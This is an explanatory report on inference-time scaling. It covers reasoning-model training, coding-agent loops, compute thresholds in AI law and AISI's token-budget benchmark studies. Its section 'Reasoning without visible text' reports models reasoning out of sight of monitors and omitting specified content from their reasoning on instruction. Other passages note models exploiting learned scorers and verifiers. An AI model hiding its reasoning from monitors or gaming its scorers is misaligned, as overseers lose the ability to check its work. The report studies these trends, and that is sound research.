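# Inference-time scaling and coding agents: what they can do and how well it is shown

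## Training compute, inference compute and coding agents

A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. From about 2020, developers improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Since 2024 they have also used inference-time scaling, or test-time scaling, which gives a finished model more computation while it works on a request. The machine-learning researcher Raschka noted in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) that every major provider now relies on some version of this. Over the same period, companies have built coding agents, which are models that read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results in a loop. Letting an agent work for longer is a form of inference-time scaling, because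 the model uses more computation on a single request.

### Tokens and the three uses of compute

Models read and write text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three quarters of an English word. Providers bill by the token, usually at different rates for input and output. Developers train reasoning models to write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which produces many tokens that never appear in the answer. OpenAI charges for these as output, so a two-line reply can cost as much as several pages of text.

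Developers use compute, meaning arithmetic operations on chips, in three stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and a training program adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Both stages change the parameters before release, so their compute counts as training compute. Inference compute is what the finished model uses on each request, with its parameters fixed.

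The distinction between training and inference compute is slightly less clear for reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of generating attempts, which is inference. This makes it use chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning reaches only 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining.

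### The older kind of scaling

Scaling up pretraining rests on an observed regularity. Developers measure a model's error on unseen text as its loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute, provided nothing else is the bottleneck. For compute, with a well-chosen model size, they fitted

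$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}$$

The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the formula as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

How should a developer divide a larger budget between model size and data? Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: for ten times the compute, 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and disagreed. They modelled the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

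$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. Their fits implied that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same training compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tests.

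Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and developers then deliberately exceeded it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they did so because a small model trained far beyond the ratio wastes some training compute but takes little compute to run.

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and about $6N$ to train on one. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, roughly four billion times fewer (ignoring the extra compute for long inputs). But once users have put 4.2 trillion tokens through the model, inference has used as much compute as training did.

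Inference is now a large part of what the leading companies spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about 4.1 billion dollars on training and 2.7 billion on inference in the same year. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

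A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each new request uses more inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes recent progress persistently expensive, since reinforcement learning improves models largely by making longer outputs useful. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees about longer outputs but doubts that the expense will persist. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, an OpenAI model from April 2025 needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, while one from December 2025 needed 5 million. The later model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five to ten times a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.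 The reported cost of an agent's project therefore applies to a particular date.

### Three forms of inference-time scaling

Extra inference compute can go into one longer attempt, several finished attempts, or a search over unfinished ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates these three approaches because they use compute differently and fail in different ways.

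A small programming task illustrates the difference. The model has to write a function that returns "true" when a whole number is a perfect square, like 25. *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (Raschka, 2025) gives two candidate solutions. One takes the square root as a decimal number and checks that it is whole. The other rounds the root down to an integer, squares it and compares the result with the original number. Both work for 25. For 10¹⁶ + 1, which isn't a square, the decimal version returns "true" because the computer rounds the root to exactly 100,000,000.

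In serial scaling, the model makes one longer attempt. It might write the decimal version first, then reason about very large numbers, reach the rounding problem and replace the method. Developers can train a model to continue like this or force it to. Raschka describes a technique that adds the word "Wait" to make the model go on reasoning. The weakness of serial scaling is that there is only one attempt, so a model that starts from a misconception has to correct it within that attempt.

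Parallel scaling means making several separate attempts, say five complete functions, and then choosing or combining. One way to choose is a vote: run all five on the same inputs and keep a function that gives the most common outputs. If three of the five use the decimal root, the vote picks the bug. The alternative is a verifier, which is anything that tells good results from bad ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model. If the verifier $V$ gives each answer $y_i$ to a problem $x$ a score, the usual rule, known as best-of-N, is simply to take the top one, in the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

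$$y^* = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; V(x, y_i)$$

The result now depends on $V$, because more attempts raise the chance that one is right, but a person or program still has to recognise it. A test suite that tries only small numbers passes both functions. Raschka describes a method called S* that addresses this gap by having the model invent an input on which two candidates that passed the tests might differ, then running both on it.

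In a search over partial attempts, the model writes only the first step of each candidate, such as taking the decimal root, taking the integer root, or counting upwards through the squares. A scorer rates these steps, the search drops the weak ones, and the model extends the rest. This saves compute on dead ends, but it carries a risk that scoring finished attempts does not. If the scorer rejects the integer root at the start, the search cannot reach the right answer, however much compute it uses afterwards.

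Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. A proof checker tests every step of a formal proof, whereas a test suite covers only the cases its author included. A second model acting as judge is weaker still. Hariri and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour longer answers and are influenced by the order in which they see them. They also note that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, because the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be one that exploits a flaw in the scorer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* with a step-by-step verifier trained on human labels of another model's solutions. Even plain best-of-N exploited it, so they had to train a different one.

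Their study is also the best-known early comparison of the three forms. They trained versions of a Google model of the time to revise answers and to judge individual steps, then tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems. Revising one answer tended to beat making fresh attempts on easier problems, while independent attempts or search worked better on harder ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched or beat best-of-N with about a quarter of its compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 samples per question.

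Snell and colleagues then asked whether inference compute can substitute for a bigger model. At equal total compute, a small model with extra inference often outperformed one about 14 times larger on easy and intermediate problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute. The models are long out of date, but it is still relevant that extra inference helped where the model already had some chance of success.

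Compute can be measured in tokens or in time, and the two measures can rank methods differently. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one long attempt used fewer tokens than voting over several, but voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because the attempts run in parallel. Hariri and colleagues conclude that a score should be attributed to the whole system, including the prompt, selection rule, verifier, budget and stopping rule, and for agents that system also includes a lot of ordinary software.

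### How a coding agent works

On its own, a model can only produce text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop to act in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools and some facts about the working folder. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

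Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates such a loop with a bug fix. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for `auth.ts`, a code file.

1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which lists three failures.
2. The model asks to read `auth.ts` and the file that holds its tests, and the harness returns their contents.
3. The model sends an edit to `auth.ts` and asks for another test run. All three tests pass.
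4. The model writes a one-line report with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Many bugs take more than one edit to fix. If a test still fails after an edit, the agent adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. This repeats until the model submits its work or a limit stops the run. Users of Anthropic's kit can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but neither is capped by default.

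This is serial scaling in which the model can also run code. Besides reasoning about perfect squares in its own text, an agent can run the function on 10¹⁶ + 1 and read the output. The test suite works as a verifier within the attempt, but it has the same weakness as before. If no test uses a large number, the agent may well submit the faulty function after it passes every test.

Each round of the loop is a new inference call on a longer prompt. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth prompt holds 100,000, and the fifty prompts together total 2.55 million. Each prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one, so providers can avoid most of the repeated computation by caching the earlier results. Bolin notes that the compute needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the session rather than to its square. Longer sessions still use more tokens, so a token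 budget, the most tokens an attempt may use before the harness stops it, is a setting for inference compute. Running several agents separately on the same job is a form of parallel scaling.

The context window also limits long sessions. It is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can use in one inference call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall the window's contents less accurately as it fills, so problems start before it is full. The common remedy is context compaction, in which the model summarises the session when it nears the limit and continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and discards old tool output, and the harness adds the agent's five most recently used files.

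Compaction loses some of the earlier context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may disappear, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file. Agents can also keep notes outside the context window or hand parts of the job to subagents, which have their own windows and often return a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. These methods let an agent keep working far beyond the limit of its context window, but late in a long project it works largely from summaries and notes, plus any files it reopens.

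A result is good evidence that an agent can complete long projects only if readers know how long the task would take a skilled person, how the agent's success was verified, how much all the attempts cost, including failed ones, and how much people helped before and during the run.

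## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1: models trained to reason at length

By 2022 researchers knew that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved a language model's answers. Companies later trained models to reason this way for thousands of tokens. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported large gains in mathematics, science and programming but did not explain the training in detail. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

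In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores. Anyone could download its parameters, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described how the company trained it.

### How DeepSeek trained the model

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. They first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any human-written reasoning. Each training step has four parts.

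1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning first and its final answer at the end.
2. A program scores every answer by fixed rules. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, while code has to pass a set of tests. Answers in the required format earn a further reward.
3. The program compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage.
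4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

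Suppose the model writes four versions of the perfect-square function described earlier, and only one of them handles 10¹⁶ + 1 correctly. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct version has an advantage of about 1.73, and each faulty one has about −0.58. (The format reward makes no difference if all four have the right format.) If two versions had passed, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a correct version gets a larger advantage when fewer versions pass. If all four had passed or all had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group, so the method depends on questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

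The advantage applies to the whole answer. If the successful version included a check on very large numbers, the update makes that kind of check more likely, along with everything else in the answer, even though no rule rewards the check itself.

To keep any one update from changing the model too much, the program maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D$$

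Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps.

An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This is hard when the reasoning is long, because the first model may later reverse what it has written. Using the group's average makes the second model unnecessary. Guo and colleagues also chose not to score reasoning tasks with neural networks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during long training.

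Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also became much longer, although no rule rewarded length, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. After step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been restricting the model's performance.

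R1-Zero's base model had already been pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning then picks out and strengthens.

The method also needs a fast and reliable way to score answers. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. As a result, R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary model on software engineering benchmarks. Its 79.8% on AIME is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle long programming projects.

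### From long answers to training data

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues used the model to help train a more polished one, R1. They collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the readable answers with correct results. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote these answers, and people checked them before they were used as R1's first training examples.

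The team repeated the idea on a larger scale after a round of reinforcement learning. They combined the best of the model's new answers with other material to make about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models to reproduce this kind of reasoning, a technique called distillation, and these models outperformed their ordinary versions.

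Inference compute can therefore have lasting value, because a developer pays once for many long attempts, a verifier picks the correct ones, and the next model trains on them. Such training also makes a model's full reasoning valuable to competitors. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes safeguards against people who try to extract that reasoning.

### Accuracy against compute: o1 and o3

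OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the compute used in reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer. With a single answer to each problem, o1 solved 74%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model. Voting over 64 answers raised o1 to 83% but GPT-4o only to 13%, so repeated sampling did not make up for the lack of the new training. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a learned scorer.

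Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that the chart for answering looks much like what brute force would produce, though he guessed that o1 did better than that. *o1 a technical primer* describes test-time scaling as exchanging inference compute for better decisions. The two charts differ in scale. A reader pointed out in a comment on the primer that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, whereas the other axis covers the compute for answers.

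In December 2024 OpenAI let the non-profit ARC Prize test a preview of its next model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1. In this benchmark the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two budgets on 100 non-public tasks.

| | Lower budget | Higher budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per task | 6 | 1,024 |
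| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The costs are estimates based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. The higher budget used about 172 times as much compute and raised the score by 11.8 percentage points. Each sampled answer averaged about 56,000 tokens at both budgets, so the extra points came from parallel scaling rather than longer reasoning.

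OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the released model scored 41% on the benchmark at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Models have since made considerable progress on ARC-AGI-2, and the series has moved on to interactive tasks. In the third version, an agent has to explore an environment, model how it works, identify a goal and carry out a plan, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so these scores no longer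 describe the best systems.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

If training a model costs $T$ and each answer costs $c$, then $n$ answers cost

$$T + n \times c$$

in total. Take two imaginary models of equal ability. The large one costs $100 million to train and 1 cent per answer. The small one costs only $10 million to train but reasons at length, so each answer costs 10 cents. For a million answers, the large model costs $100.01 million in total and the small one $10.1 million. At a billion answers they both cost $110 million. At ten billion, the large model costs $200 million and the small one just over $1 billion.

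Long reasoning is a cheap way to get a strong model for a few difficult questions, but it is expensive for a mass market. If training costs $T$ and generating each answer costs $c$, the average cost over $n$ answers is $T/n + c$, which stays above $c$ however large $n$ is. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that falling prices reduce $c$ over time.

A customer can also buy a better answer without waiting for a new model. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord contrasted this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Ord expects inference scaling to make access unequal, and gave the example of an OpenAI subscription at ten times the usual price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests that expensive queries matter little for most uses if returns are logarithmic everywhere. But if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100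 query could not, the few who could pay for it would have something that nobody else had.

### Laws that count training compute

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models or companies need closer attention. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the research organisation GovAI, gives three examples. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Biden administration's executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶. California's law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold to decide which firms must meet its transparency rules.

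R1-Zero shows how such a threshold can miss a large change in ability. Its accuracy on AIME rose fivefold during reinforcement learning, in which it generated about 5.3 million answers. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Kaplan and colleagues' rule of six operations per parameter and training token, counting only active parameters. Even if every R1-Zero answer had reached the highest limit of 65,536 tokens, generating the answers and training on them would have taken roughly 10²³ operations, or about 3% of pretraining, leaving aside the extra compute for long inputs. The total is still a third of the EU threshold.

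The o3 preview's training compute was the same whether a task cost $26 or $4,560. A revenue threshold like California's at least covers large companies however they get their results.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

Reinforcement learning could make answers of the same length better or make longer answers worthwhile. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate these two effects using data from Epoch AI. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model.

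For each benchmark, Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. That distance is the gain from reinforcement learning when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
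| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's researchers had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each source by comparing the base model with the reasoning model in its "no thinking" mode. They noted that answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the base model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length, but his analysis covers only one pair of models from one company. Any other difference between the two models would also count as part of the reinforcement learning gain.

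In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) expects reinforcement learning to improve models too little at a fixed answer length to drive progress. He expects more of the progress to come from inference-time scaling, and thinks very capable AI will therefore take longer to arrive.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes what Ord counts as inference scaling. Longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. If an agent moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times the compute, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. Redwood Research would therefore call a gain inference scaling only if it raises the AI's cost as a fraction of the human cost. By this measure, a model that does more at the same fraction of human cost has improved in some other way, and further progress of that kind does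 not make AI labour less competitive.

For a maths question of fixed difficulty, Ord's percentages show how much of the improvement a buyer has to pay for again with each answer. They are weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because the small benefit that GPT-4o got from 64 attempts suggests that the longer answers would have been worth much less without the training. For agents, whose tasks are getting longer, Redwood Research's comparison with human cost is more useful.

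### When longer reasoning hurts

Guo and colleagues noticed that R1 sometimes reasoned far too long about simple questions. This wastes money, and longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some tasks asked trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, but added irrelevant numbers. The longer Claude models of the time reasoned, the more these numbers distracted them. OpenAI's models were less distracted but tended to mistake a question for a famous problem it resembled. When models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning could shift them from sensible assumptions to spurious patterns in the data.

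Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts performance in ordinary use. But given these results, we can't safely assume that a larger reasoning budget is harmless.

### Reasoning without visible text

Written reasoning had the advantage that people and monitoring programs could read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. But in September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers thought GPT-6 Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

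The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since measured this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models AISI tested.

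That is a much larger jump than the earlier trend would suggest. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of success on questions that take a person about three minutes, and this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. With written reasoning, the length of software tasks that models could finish had doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Their three minutes and AISI's 40 are not directly comparable, because AISI used only mathematics and compared models with a much stronger group of people.

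Part of the cause seems to be ordinary progress in pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times on each token and so does more computation before it writes anything. If the report is right, token counts understate Astra's inference compute compared with that of o1 or R1.

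Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. AISI told models to leave out specified content, and 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning.

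## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at growing token budgets

When AISI tests what agents can do, it has to set a limit on how many tokens they may use. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that this limit had begun to matter in cybersecurity tests. Earlier models had often stalled, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Since November 2025, leading models had been able to use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens productively, and they solved some tasks for the first time.

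AISI then tested whether this held in other fields, in a June 2026 study covering up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the results and adds some analysis.

### How the tests worked

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model has to do | Largest budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 | Complete technical jobs on a command line | 10 million |
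| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Change existing software so that it passes tests | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 12 | Solve hard mathematics problems | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | Answer expert academic questions exactly | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | Answer medical questions, graded on criteria set by doctors | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 | Break into a small system and find a hidden string | 50 million |
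| The Last Ones | 1 | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 100 million |

AISI reused earlier results for the two cybersecurity benchmarks and ran six models on the other five. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 for Anthropic and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 for OpenAI. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. The harness was a plain agent loop with context compaction.

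Most benchmarks accept one answer per attempt, but these tests allowed several. After each submission, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try something quite different. In the no-feedback condition, the harness sent the same acknowledgement whether the answer was right or wrong. In the oracle condition, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a correct answer ended the attempt. Attempts also ended at the token cap, or when a small judge model flagged the agent for repeatedly submitting the same answer.

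### Success as a curve

For each attempt $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens used by the time of its first correct submission. The share of $N$ attempts solved by token count $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose four of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The curve stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million. HealthBench gives partial marks, so there the curve uses the best score so far.

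To see whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out, the team compared its height $y$ at the cap with its height at half the cap:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The gain from the last doubling in tokens, divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30), gives the gain per tenfold increase. For example, a model that succeeds in 57% of its attempts within 5 million tokens and 60% within 10 million is gaining 3 / 0.30, or about 10, percentage points per tenfold increase. The team called a rate below 1 point weak growth.

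That threshold is very sensitive on small benchmarks. FrontierMath's 12 tasks give only 60 attempts per model and condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and raises $g$ to about 5.5. The curve also can't fall, because an attempt still counts as a success even if the agent later abandons the right answer. So it can't show the kind of harm from longer reasoning that Gema and colleagues found.

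### What larger budgets added

The team compared each cap with the top of the range that published evaluations typically use, and averaged the gain across models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
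| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. TerminalBench's gain looks tiny mainly because its budget rose only from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. Per tenfold increase, its scores were rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were close to flat by this measure too.

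The typical budgets for the two software benchmarks are also generous. Their leaderboards limit time or the number of rounds, so AISI used its own runs to estimate how many tokens an agent uses before reaching those limits. The estimate of 7.3 million for TerminalBench is based on the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, although the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI reports that raising the budget from a lower starting point, 1 million tokens, to 10 million improved performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. So coding agents benefit from millions of tokens, and the usual tests already allow for much of that benefit.

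The token caps strongly affected the cybersecurity results. About 8% of the CTF tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The token counts followed a power law in the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long would take 5 to 10 times as many tokens. (AISI's rough examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, imply a much steeper rise.) Some of the gain from a higher cap therefore comes from letting the agent finish tasks that need that many tokens anyway, which Redwood Research would not count as inference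 scaling.

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated how long a cybersecurity task, measured by the time a human would need, can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the measured pace of progress depends partly on the token budget the tester chose.

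### Resubmission and feedback

Allowing more than one submission improved results on all five main benchmarks. The next table gives the increase from the first submission to the highest level reached.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle (points) | Average (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain (without / with oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3 / 3 |
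| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 12 / 13 |

Access to an oracle that reported whether an answer was correct raised eventual success most on Humanity's Last Exam. Its questions have short answers, and a model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. The team removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents couldn't work through the options. The oracle also clearly raised eventual success on SWE-Bench Pro, though by less, and the differences on the other three benchmarks were not statistically significant. Agents on TerminalBench already get error messages from the commands they run, which may be why the oracle helped them less, but they needed far fewer submissions when they had it.

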